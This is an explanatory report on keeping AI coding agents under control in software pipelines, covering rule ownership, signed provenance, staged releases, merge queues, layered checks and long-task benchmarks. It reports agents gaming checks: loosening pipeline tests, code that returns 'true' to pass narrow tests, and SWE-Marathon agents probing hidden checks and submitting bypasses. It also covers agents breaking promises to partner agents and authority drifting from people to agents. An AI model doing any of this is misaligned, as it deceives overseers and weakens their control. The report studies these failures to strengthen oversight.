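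Other links depend on the agent's cooperation. The system is meant to connect every requirement with the files that implement it and the tests that check it, but the agent has to report these connections by calling a tool as it works. If it edits a file without reporting it, the system flags the file only at the next comparison. If it reports the wrong test for a requirement, there may be no warning at all. Agents also use the tools to record that they have handed work to a specialist. Such a record proves that somebody called the tool, but not that the specialist did a proper review.

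In one trial with 26 requirements, the system blocked the final stage because one requirement had code but no registered test. Catching this missing entry was useful, but easier than catching a false one, which ordinary code can't detect.

### Protecting the rules

The simplest protection is to give the rules a different owner from the code. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend that a repository list code owners for its pipeline and infrastructure folders, switch off automatic merging there and require approval from at least one person other than the author. The organisation should also assign owners to the agents' instruction files and to the code-owner list, since an agent that can edit the list can remove the owners. In Aliabadi's repository, agents may add entries to records freely, but the owner must approve any edit to a rule or check.

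Agents should still be able to propose changes to the rules. Only seven of the 40 agent-written pipeline changes in Jiang and Lysenko's factory loosened a check, so a ban would also have blocked the other 33. A project can also need more checks than people can write without agents' help. *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Davis, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project built mainly by agents in about 20 weeks that ended up with 102 gate scripts and 747 files of custom code checks.

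The owner should focus on proposals that weaken something. Ordinary code can compare the checks that run before a merge under the old and new rules and report the differences. For the refund change, the pipeline's owner would then see "the refund test will no longer run before merge" beside the agent's description, "speed up the pipeline".

#### Which files count as rules

Protecting only the pipeline file is not enough, because the file usually calls scripts and reads settings stored elsewhere. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined the history of 20 public repositories and found 542 commits that changed something a pipeline or policy would read when it ran. In 296 of them (54.6%), the main file that a person would have approved stayed the same. In a demonstration on a copy of one repository, Hossen edited one line in a settings file to lower the number of human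 approvals for high-risk changes from one to zero, and a check on the approved policy file did not detect the change.

Hossen defines the authority set *A* of a run as the repository files that the run is configured to read. An approval covering the set of files *S* is sound if *S* contains all of *A*, and exact if *S* = *A*. A sound approval that isn't exact is safe but leads to needless renewals when unrelated files change. Across the 20 repositories, an exact approval would have needed renewal after about one commit in ten.

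When an approval covers a single run, the organisation can avoid the problem by running exactly the approved version of the whole repository. It still needs the list for standing rules, such as those that assign an owner to certain paths. An agent can draft the list but shouldn't make the final decision on what it includes. In Hossen's tests, two coding agents covered every relevant file in 59 of 62 runs. In two of the other three, the agent left out all 42 files that defined the cloud servers and their permissions, yet the record looked as well formed as the rest. The 20 repositories were chosen because their pipelines depend on other files, and three of them supplied most of the 296 commits, so the share elsewhere may differ considerably.

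#### Signatures and their keys

Signed provenance extends this protection to the finished software. Provenance is a record of where a release came from, including the code version, the pipeline that built it and the checks that ran. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the record. The production environment can then reject any package without a validly signed record, including one that an agent built in its own workspace and tried to deploy directly.

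This works only if the agent can't use the key. The key should be on a separate machine or in a signing service that accepts requests only from the protected release job, not in the agent's workspace or under the same user account. The release job needs an owner too, because an agent that can edit the job can obtain a signature without seeing the key. Production should also compare the pipeline version in the record with the approved one. Otherwise, it could accept a release built after somebody moved the refund test to the nightly run, because the signature would still be valid.

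#### Testing that a gate still fails

A gate that has stopped working looks the same as a gate with nothing to reject. To tell them apart, the shop can keep a small set of bad changes and submit them to a copy of the pipeline every night and whenever somebody edits the rules. One change pays a refund twice, another contains a fake payment key, and a third edits the pipeline without its owner's approval. The pipeline must reject each one for the expected reason, because a change that fails over a spelling mistake in the code doesn't test the refund check. If an agent moved the refund test so that it ran at night instead of before merging, the double refund would pass the merge gate in the copy, and the shop would find out before a real double refund got through.

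Permissions need testing too. Jiang and Lysenko found that listing the tools an agent may use did not by itself enforce permissions on GitHub. They have since written a setup procedure that tests each restriction before any agent starts running on its schedule, but they haven't yet evaluated the procedure.

Organisations can also plant errors to measure how much a check misses. Aliabadi added 20 false statements to a repository that already had 47 known outdated ones, and ran a monthly language-model audit on it. A single run found about half of the known outdated statements, though at least 93% of what it reported was correct. Agents must not be able to read or edit the planted errors, or they could tune the check to those few cases.

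### When small extensions of authority add up

Under all these protections, the owner can still approve a change, and will often have good reason to. Barnes and colleagues worry that a series of such approvals could move control over releases from people to agents without anyone choosing that outcome. For example, an agent that may write patches might later be allowed to edit the pipeline, and then to adjust the thresholds for deployment. They raise this as an open question and report no case of it happening. GitHub recently added options to skip the wait before pipeline runs and to count an AI reviewer's approval, and an administrator could reasonably turn on either.

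The shop might grant its agents these permissions over nine months:

| Month | The agents may now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January | Rerun tests that fail because the network dropped | People were only pressing a button |
| March | Mark a test as unreliable, so that it no longer blocks a merge | One faulty test had held up everyone for two days |
| June | Approve each other's changes to the refund page | Reviewers had not objected to one since winter |
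| September | Merge any approved change that passes the pipeline | Approved changes were waiting overnight |

A person agreed to each of these modest requests. By September, one agent can change the refund page and mark the failing test as unreliable, a second can approve the change, and the first can merge it. No person has decided whether to make that change, and no entry in the table shows that the agents can do this together.

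Reviewing each new permission by itself will miss what the permissions allow in combination, so the shop should compare the agents' full set of permissions with a fixed starting point, such as last January's, and not just with last month's. It can also sample recent releases and trace each one back to the last point at which a person could have stopped it and had the information to do so. If 5% of changes reached customers without such a point in January and 40% did in September, authority has moved away from people, regardless of the written policy. Somebody should decide whether 40% is acceptable.

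Barnes and colleagues suggest measuring how often people override agents, how often reviewers step in, and how often agents break the limits on what they may do, especially when they alter the pipeline's rules. The first two are hard to interpret alone, because a fall in overrides from 8% of changes to 1% could mean either that the agents have improved or that people have stopped checking their work. Dummy releases like those suggested for testing approvers would help to show which.

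Permissions can also expire. If the agents' permission to mark tests as unreliable expired after three months, the shop would have to decide in June whether to renew it, at the same meeting where it was considering letting agents approve each other's work.

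## Releasing in stages and correcting after merge

Some defective changes will get past every check, however well an organisation protects its rules. The organisation can limit the damage by releasing a new version to a few customers first, watching for problems and withdrawing it if any appear. Some teams also remove most of the checks required before merge, because they expect to lose less by fixing faults afterwards than by making every change wait.

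### From merge to the last customer

A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off while the program runs. The refund code can be in production for weeks with its flag off, and no customer will see a "Refund" button. The shop can then turn the flag on for its own staff, for a random 5% of customers or for everyone, and turn it off again in seconds without a new release.

In a canary release, a few servers run a new version of the whole program and receive a small share of the visits, while the rest keep the old version. This method also covers changes that have no switch, such as an update to an outside library.

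For refunds, the sequence might be:

1. The team deploys the new version, with refunds switched off, to one server in twenty. Even unused refund code could slow down the checkout or crash the program.
2. A monitoring program compares errors, response times and completed orders on that server with those on the other nineteen over the same hours. Comparing them with yesterday's figures could confuse a fault with a Saturday rush.
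3. If the new version does worse than an agreed limit, the monitoring program sends all visits back to the old version. This is automatic rollback.
4. Otherwise the new version spreads to a quarter of the servers and then to all of them.
5. The release manager turns refunds on for staff, then for 5% of customers, then for everyone, with a wait at each stage.

The limit for rollback needs some care, because a sound release can exceed it by chance. If the limit is three standard deviations above a measure's average, a normally distributed measure exceeds it about 0.135% of the time. A program that checks every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would then roll back a sound release about once every two and a half days. Returning to a version that worked an hour ago is usually harmless, though, unlike the automatic repairs that disrupted the healthcare platform.

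Anyone who can change a feature flag can release software, so flag settings need the same protection as the pipeline file. Otherwise, an agent without permission to deploy could give customers refunds by editing one setting.

### How many requests it takes to see a fault

If a fault affects a share *p* of requests, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault affects 1 in 1,000 requests, a canary has a 63% chance of hitting it within 1,000 requests and a 95% chance within 3,000. If the shop gets 200,000 page requests a day, a 5% canary receives 10,000 of them and reaches 3,000 in about seven hours. But if customers ask for only 600 refunds a day, the canary receives 30 of them and would take 100 days to reach 3,000. The small first stage still limits how much money a bad version can lose, but it is a poor way to find rare faults in a feature that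 people seldom use.

A fault can also occur without anybody noticing. If each occurrence leads to an alarm or a complaint with probability *q*, the chance of finding out about the fault is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. A customer who receives £40 twice has little reason to complain. If one in ten such customers complains, the shop needs about 30,000 refunds for a 95% chance of hearing about the fault, which takes 50 days with refunds turned on for everyone.

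Ordinary errors make detection slower still. Suppose 1% of page requests already fail for unrelated reasons and the new version raises this to 1.1%. The canary needs roughly 90,000 requests, or nine days of traffic, to have an 80% chance of telling the two versions apart with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

With silent data corruption, *q* may be zero. For example, the refund code might record the full price of each returned item and ignore the customer's discount. Nothing crashes and every page loads on time, but the accounts are wrong, and so is every backup made from then on. More traffic won't reveal the error. The shop needs to check the data itself, for example with a nightly program that compares recorded refunds with the payment provider's statement and with what each customer paid.

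### OpenAI's experiment with few gates

The OpenAI product with no hand-written code is a prominent example of correcting after merge. Lopopolo writes that the team started from an empty repository in late August 2025 and had Codex generate even the first instruction file. The engineers described tasks and improved the agents' tools. The team grew to seven engineers, who averaged 3.5 merged changes each per day. Hundreds of OpenAI staff have used the product, and some outsiders tested an early version. The team estimates that the work took about a tenth as long as writing the code by hand would have, but it had no comparison group.

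An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change. Codex then reviews its own work, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they approve. Human review is optional, and few checks can block a merge. When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it instead of delaying the work.

Human testing soon became the bottleneck, so the team let each agent start its own copy of the product, operate it through browser tools and read its logs. An agent can now reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, write a fix and record a second video of the fix working. Some runs last more than six hours.

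The team is much stricter about the structure of the code. Each business area has a fixed series of layers, from data types through configuration, storage and services to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Linters, programs that check source code against rules, enforce this structure. Codex wrote the linters, and their error messages include instructions to the agent for fixing the violation.

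#### Why correcting can be cheaper than waiting

Lopopolo's reasoning is that agents produce far more than people can attend to, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Let *w* be the average cost of holding a change at a gate, *d* the share of changes that are defective, *c* the share of those that the gate catches, and *L* the average extra cost of fixing such a defect after merge instead of before. The gate is worth having if

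*d* × *c* × *L* > *w*

If 20% of changes are defective and the gate catches 75% of those, as assumed earlier, and waiting costs $5 per change, the gate saves money only when fixing a defect late costs over $33 more than fixing it early. Another agent run adds only about $17, the cost of a merge in Jiang and Lysenko's factory. The gate is worth its cost if late fixes typically involve losses like the $5,000 from overpaying 100 customers by $50 each.

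The argument for correcting faults after merge depends on somebody noticing a fault soon, an agent fixing it quickly, and little permanent harm occurring in between. An internal test product meets these conditions fairly well because its users are mostly colleagues who can report faults directly. Lopopolo writes that having so few gates would be irresponsible where output is low. But high output alone doesn't justify having so few, because a faulty payment change can send money to the wrong people even when agents merge 100 changes a day.

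#### Cleaning up, and how the codebase has fared

Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. The team used to spend every Friday removing poor code by hand, and could not keep up. It then wrote its preferences down as mechanical rules, such as using a shared helper function instead of writing a new one. Background agents now regularly look for violations and propose small repairs. Most of these take a person less than a minute to review and then merge automatically.

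This is also correction after merge, but it corrects the code's structure. Böckeler (2026), of the consultancy Thoughtworks, found in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* that the write-up focuses on maintainability and lacks verification of what the product does. She also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. The agents' videos provide some evidence of behaviour, but the agent that wrote the fix also chooses what to film.

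Lopopolo warns that the results depend on this repository's structure and tools, and that other teams shouldn't expect them without a similar investment. The team also doesn't know whether the design of a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years.

ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a summary of a later talk by Lopopolo, covers the team's work up to about the middle of 2026. By then each engineer was producing 70 changes a week. ZenML gives the earlier rate as 3.5 a week, but Lopopolo's original figure was 3.5 a day, which fits 1,500 changes by three engineers in five months. The rate therefore rose about fourfold, not twentyfold. People still reviewed plans for work lasting weeks, because agents go wrong when a plan is vague. In long Friday meetings, engineers also listed what they disliked in the week's code and looked for ways to avoid giving the same feedback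 twice. The summary shows that the team could keep getting faster, but it doesn't show how often the product broke, because it gives no counts of defects, incidents or reversed changes.

### StrongDM's factory

StrongDM, a security software company, also does without human code review, but it puts most of its effort into testing before release. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's chief technology officer, describes a team that three people founded in July 2025. The team's members neither write nor review code. They specify what the software should do, and agents build and test it until it does.

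The team's early agents took shortcuts, such as code that returned "true" whatever the input, which is enough to pass a narrow test. McCarthy's answer was to use scenarios, each a complete account of something a user wants to do. The team often stores them outside the codebase, like held-out tests. A language model judges the results, and the team calculates a score across all scenarios:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs

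An average like this can hide serious faults. If 9,990 of 10,000 runs succeed, satisfaction is 99.9%, whether the other ten loaded a page slowly or gave an unauthorised person access to confidential files. Some scenarios in security software should therefore have to succeed every time, but McCarthy describes no separate rule for them.

StrongDM runs the scenarios against its Digital Twin Universe, a set of working imitations of outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Drive. Agents built these imitations too. According to *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that responds in the same way. The agent aimed for full compatibility with popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to the real service. The team can run thousands of scenarios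 an hour against the imitations, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real service.

Such a twin would help the shop catch the double refund that appears only when the payment provider is slow. It could delay its replies, and the shop could run 3,000 refunds in an afternoon instead of waiting 100 days for customers to request them. But a twin reproduces only the behaviour that somebody documented or observed. If the same model writes both the twin and the refund code, and misreads the provider's documentation the same way in both, the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

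McCarthy suggests that a factory has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use. Willison, an independent developer who visited the team in October 2025, calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

There is little evidence of how well the method works. Willison saw working demonstrations of the twins and of simulated users running through scenarios. StrongDM has also published CXDB, a program of about 32,000 lines that stores agents' conversation histories, and StrongDM's *Factory* lists an identity platform among its products. These show that the method can produce working software. But McCarthy does not report a defect rate, incidents or a comparison with reviewed code, so it is unclear whether the scenarios catch what a reviewer would have caught.

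A failure would also raise the question of who is responsible. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's rules reverse the usual way of assigning responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. If a customer's files leaked, the company could show which scenarios it had run, but nobody could say they had read the code and judged it safe.

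### What volume does to merging

Two changes can each pass the tests and still fail when combined. For example, one agent might rename the function that calculates a refund while another adds a page that calls it by the old name. The changes are in different files, so Git can merge them without a conflict, but the new page won't work.

A merge queue prevents this:

1. Each approved change joins a line.
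2. The pipeline applies the first change to the latest shared code and tests the result.
3. If the tests pass, the change merges. If they fail, it goes back to its author.
4. The pipeline tests the next change against the shared code as it now stands.

If the tests take ten minutes, a queue that handles one change at a time can merge 144 a day. That is enough for Jiang and Lysenko's factory even at its peak of 115, but a busier team has to test changes in batches. If each change has a 95% chance of passing, a batch of 20 has about a 36% chance (0.95^20). When a batch fails, the pipeline has to split it and test the parts.

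Everything also stops when the queue breaks. The testing company mabl reports in *Reliable builds are the actual unlock* (2026) that it has lost a day at a time to this.

*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what happens at a much larger scale. The company averaged about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and reported more than 30,000 a day as of September. The higher figure may describe the busiest days. Willison (2026), under the same title, describes a company chart in which merges ran at about 17,000 a day in early September and peaked at 30,401 on the 9th.

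At 30,000 changes a day, one merges every three seconds, and about 200 merge during a ten-minute test. Even if each had a 99% chance of passing, all 200 would pass only about 13% of the time. Anthropic found that it could not effectively use a merge queue that locks the whole repository, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic ditched Git for its own version control system* (2026). It now relies more on automated tests that run between merge and deployment. Changes still conflict, but Claude usually resolves the conflicts quickly.

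The shared codebase can therefore contain faults at any moment, and the important check moves to deployment. The company has to find a recent version that passes its tests and release it. When a test fails after 1,000 merges, a program can find the responsible change in about ten steps by testing the version halfway through, then repeating this on the half that contains the fault. Undoing the change is harder if dozens of later ones already build on it. Corrections take more work the longer a fault goes unnoticed, and at this rate 1,250 merges happen every hour.

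#### Replacing Git

Storing and copying the code also became a problem. Each automated job needs a checkout, a copy of the files it will work on, and Anthropic's pipeline makes about 25 million checkouts a day. A compressed copy of the code is more than 25 gigabytes, so sending all of it for every checkout would transfer over 600 million gigabytes a day. Anthropic had kept Git working with partial copies and several hundred internal mirrors. A team of seven then built a replacement called Scion and moved the whole codebase to it in five months.

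Scion does most of the work on central servers and sends each job only the files it needs. A server can also apply a change to the latest code, so agents don't have to download every new version and try again. typesanitizer points out in *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke* that Facebook was already using that technique in 2017. Scion needs about one two-hundredth of the processing power and memory of the old mirrors, and it freed a quarter of the processor capacity that the pipeline had been using.

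The bottleneck then moved to building and testing the software, according to Rojas's *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* (2026). That part of the system was already under strain. The number of pipeline jobs had grown 25-fold in six months, according to an earlier Anthropic post cited in 杨's *Anthropic 7人团队使用Claude以5个月时间重造全新源码系统Scion* (2026). Anthropic expects each improvement to bring in still more code and other organisations to meet the same problem within months, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reinvents Source Control As Claude Floods the World With Code* (2026).

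Rojas also mentions critics who doubt that people can meaningfully check so many changes. At ten minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 625 people. That workload is hard to reconcile with the statement to O'Reilly that Anthropic's engineers must understand every line an agent creates, unless many of the changes are trivial. The published gains are in speed and capacity and don't show how many faulty changes reach users.

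### What happens to reliability

Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* gives some of the more useful figures on outcomes. The company, which sells software for monitoring other software, had about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024. It had 32 in the first quarter of 2026, when merged changes were at about 2.5 times their earlier level, and 53 in the second. Incidents per change were therefore about 31% below the earlier rate in the first quarter and, if merged changes stayed at the same level, about 15% above it in the second. Honeycomb concludes that incidents grow roughly in line with the number of changes, and that the extra incidents have strained the teams that deal with them.

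Honeycomb now tries to keep each failure small instead of holding the number of incidents steady. It uses feature flags, narrow permissions, barriers between components, and deploy trains, which release merged changes in scheduled groups. It reports that AI-written code has not deleted a database or corrupted customer data. That is encouraging, but Honeycomb has no comparison group to show that these measures prevented such failures, and some corruption could have gone unnoticed. Its staff also still approve every change, so its record can't support removing human review.

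Intercom, a customer-service software company, does let AI approve some changes, 19.2% of them as of April 2026. Honeycomb relays its figures for how often the company later reversed a change:

| | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Backend code | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend code | 0.22% | 2.00% |

Changes written by people were about ten times as likely to need reversing, but this may be because people get the harder and riskier work, as Honeycomb warns. A reversal rate also counts only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by reversing the change, so it would miss the faulty fixes that Jiang and Lysenko's factory shipped before anyone reported them. Intercom's downtime from breaking changes is better evidence because it measures harm to customers. It fell by 35% while the company doubled how often it deployed. Intercom had built detailed review instructions and tools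 before it let AI approve changes, so a company that only switched on automatic approval might see a very different result.

### What a rollback cannot undo

Refunds already paid are not the only thing that a rollback leaves in place.

Deleted data can be restored only from a usable backup, and anything customers did after the backup was made is lost. A password or key that appears in a public repository is no longer secret, even if somebody deletes it a minute later, because Git keeps the old version and others may have copied it. The owner has to cancel it, issue a new one and find out whether anyone used the old one. The scan for secrets therefore has to run before the agent uploads anything.

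The publisher of a package, which is code that other people's programs download and use, can withdraw a bad version, but not from computers that already have it, and withdrawing it can break programs that depend on it. Likewise, a reverse script can recreate a column that a database migration removed, but not the column's contents.

The refund change contains both kinds of work:

| Part | What going back restores | What remains | What to do before release |
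|---|---|---|---|
| Refund page | The old page | Nothing lasting | Release in stages |
| Payment code | The old code | Money already sent | Hold each refund for an hour and cap the daily total |
| Table of refunds | Nothing is lost if it's still empty | Records of real payments after the first refund | Keep the table even if the shop withdraws refunds |
| "Refunded" status | The old list of statuses | Orders that the old code can't interpret | First release code that can read the new status |
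| Pipeline step | The old sequence of steps | Changes made by migrations that it ran | Require a tested backup before each migration |

A delay can make an irreversible action reversible for a while, as Railway's 48-hour wait before deletion does. If the shop holds each refund for an hour, a program can look for duplicates and cancel them before any money moves. A daily cap limits the loss from faulty refunds that the program misses. At the 5% stage, the shop expects about 30 refunds of £40 a day, or £1,200. A cap of £2,000 would rarely block valid refunds, and if a fault paid everyone repeatedly, the shop could lose at most £2,000 before the next day.

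The shop should first release a version that can read the new "refunded" status but never sets it, and wait until every server and the warehouse software run that version. Then it can start creating refunded orders, because any rollback would return to a version that can read them. If the migration and the payment code go out together and the code fails, automatic rollback restores a program that doesn't recognise the status and might ship the jumper again. Any step that removes an old column should wait until no running version uses it, and a person should approve that step separately, because switching a flag can't restore the deleted data.

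## Whether stacked layers are enough as agent tasks grow

The shop's refund change has to pass tests, a review agent, a human approver and a staged release. Each layer misses some faults, and the argument for stacking them is that few faults get past them all. The number that get through depends on whether the layers miss the same faults and on how much work an agent hands over at once.

### How miss rates combine

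Suppose agents introduce 1,000 defects in a year. The tests miss 40% of them, the review agent misses 28% and the approver misses 50%. These numbers are illustrative, although 28% is also the share of known bugs that Claude Opus 5 missed on CRBugBench. If missing a defect at one layer says nothing about the chance of missing it at the next, the number that escape is

1,000 × 0.40 × 0.28 × 0.50 = 56

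The best single layer would have let 280 through. A fourth layer that missed half of all defects would cut the 56 to 28.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 defects are invisible to every layer because the specification is wrong. The shop's written rule might tell the agent to refund the full price of an item that the customer bought at a discount. The code follows the rule, the tests confirm it, the review agent finds no difference between the two, and the approver sees the amount that the rule predicts. Each layer has the same overall miss rate as before, but all three now miss the same 100 defects. Of the other 900, the tests miss 300, the review agent 180 and the approver 400, so the number that escape is

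100 + 900 × (300/900) × (180/900) × (400/900) ≈ 127

That is more than twice as many. A fourth layer with a 50% miss rate would only reduce the 127 to about 112, and adding more layers like it could not bring the total below 100.

The separate miss rates therefore don't determine how many defects escape. Rates of 40%, 28% and 50% are consistent with no escapes, if some layer always catches what the others miss. They are also consistent with 280 escapes, if everything the review agent misses gets past the other two. A more useful figure is how often a layer misses the defects that earlier layers let through. In the first of the earlier examples, the approver misses 50% of those defects. In the second, it misses 79%, or 127 of the 160 that reach it. To estimate this figure, the shop has to trace faults that customers find back through every layer, because the invisible defects appear in no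 earlier record.

The CRBugBench results allow a rough check of whether agents and people miss the same bugs. Opus 5 missed a larger share of the bugs that human reviewers had missed than of those they had caught, so the agent's blind spots partly overlap with people's.

#### The 1986 experiment

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. This works well only if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs.

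Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Programmers working separately had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents and found much the same pattern.

All 27 students wrote the same program from the same specification, whereas layers of control can do different jobs. A compiler, a nightly comparison with the payment provider's statement and a person testing a refund in staging have less in common than 27 attempts at one program. The experiment shows that separate authorship is weak evidence of independence, but it doesn't show that stacking layers is futile. Its finding matters most when a company stacks several reviews by similar language models.

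### Why larger tasks are harder to control

Suppose each unit of work, such as one small pull request, has a 2% chance of containing a fault that escapes every layer. For a task of *n* units, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − 0.98^*n*

This is about 64% for 50 units and about 98% for 200. To bring the chance for 50 units down to 5%, the shop would have to cut the risk per unit from 2% to about 0.1%.

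This assumes that the risk per unit stays the same as tasks grow, but that risk probably rises. CRBugBench showed that review agents find a smaller share of the bugs in larger changes. Larger tasks also have more pairs of parts that could conflict, since five parts form 10 pairs and 50 parts form 1,225. If one pair in 1,000 conflicted, the chance of at least one conflict would rise from 1% to about 71%. The increase should be smaller in real software, where most parts never interact. However, testing each part alone would miss all of these conflicts.

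A larger task also involves more design choices that nobody specified. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the company Snorkel, gives some idea of how agents handle these, because its basic score leaves out design preferences and its "tasteful" score includes them. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest basic score of the four models compared in July 2026, at 56.8%, but a tasteful score of only 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 46.5% and 29.1%. Functional tests alone would not have revealed this difference, and a company that looked only at the basic score would have picked the model with the worst designs by the benchmark's standard. That standard may not match a given company's, and newer models have appeared since.

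Finally, people make fewer decisions per unit of work. If the agent delivers 50 small changes as one finished feature instead of separately, the shop has one chance rather than 50 to notice that the agent has misunderstood how refunds should work, and by then the mistake may affect all 50 changes.

### Agents on tasks that take people weeks

Agents now rarely fail at short, well-specified tasks. Claude Opus 5 solves 97–98% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that take a person under an hour, according to Vals AI, which benchmarks language models.

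*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 much longer tasks. Each would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, but the agents had between two and ten hours. One task was to write a C compiler and another was to build a working copy of Stripe's payments service. In most tasks the agents could run some visible checks as they worked, but hidden checks determined success. Thirteen combinations of model and harness attempted each task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs.

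No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. The average run used 27.2 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A few very large runs raised that average, and the median was 7.6 million. About 0.5% of the tokens were new text from the model, and most were earlier material that the harness sent again at each step.

The researchers had a language model classify 526 of the failures. In 42% the agent submitted code that didn't work, and in 31% it ran out of time. The agent showed signs of poor checking in 99.6% of the failures, so it might have found the fault before submitting if it had tested its work better.

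In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards a shortcut, such as probing the hidden checks or opening a file that contained the solution. In 10.2% of runs, it submitted work that included a clear attempt to bypass the checks. Among the models with the most runs, the rate of such submissions ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0% for GPT-5.5.

The researchers identified 132 bypasses, none of which earned credit. They had an agent attack each task before they used it, blocked some routes to cheating during the runs, and combined several kinds of check afterwards. This is good evidence for layers, with two reservations. The researchers could count only cheating that left a trace, so the true number may be higher. They could also test their checks against a correct, human-written solution to every task, whereas the shop has no correct refund feature to compare with its agent's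 version.

The newest models tested in the June 2026 paper were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a later test of GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, the agent looked for shortcuts in 3 of 100 runs and submitted no bypass, according to the lead author, Desai. The result is an encouraging sign on cheating, but it doesn't show whether newer models complete more of the tasks.

### Agents that have to work together

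Large tasks often involve several agents, and *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of this. It gave two agents different features to add to the same codebase. The features were compatible but usually required edits to overlapping code. Each agent worked in its own copy and could message the other. A program then merged their code and ran the tests for both features.

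Across 652 tasks, the success rate for pairs of agents was about 30% lower on average than for one agent building both features alone. The drop was larger for the strongest models. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. In a trial of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

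The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly improve success. In one case, two agents carefully agreed who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, so the merged program failed. The same could happen at the shop if one agent recorded refunds in pounds and another read them as pence.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs closely. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained its plan and the other carried on as if the first agent's work would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. Its partner couldn't check, because the two worked in separate copies of the code.

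The results date from January 2026, both leading models are now over a year old, and the experiment had no coordinator, which many real systems have. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often today's teams of agents fail. The mistake over values is likely to persist, because two changes can merge cleanly and still rest on different assumptions.

### What a one-week time horizon means

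The usual measure of how large a task agents can handle is METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

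When Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), leading models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, describes these capabilities in its title as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

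At that pace, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year. If the shop still approved each task once, each approval could cover about ten times as much work.

An agent with a 50% horizon of one week fails in half its attempts at week-long tasks, so a company can't hand over a week's work and expect to get it back finished. Repeating an attempt may not help. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

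The tasks are also easier to check than most real work. METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and compares agents with people who have no previous knowledge of the project. The November update added more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

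*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison mixes different tasks and methods, so the exact ratios mean little, but a gap that large is a good reason for a company to measure agents on its own work.

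Even within METR's tasks, the length of the time horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's completion times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time is more reliable and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a steady doubling doesn't mean that difficulty grows steadily.

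### A very large task with a complete check

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

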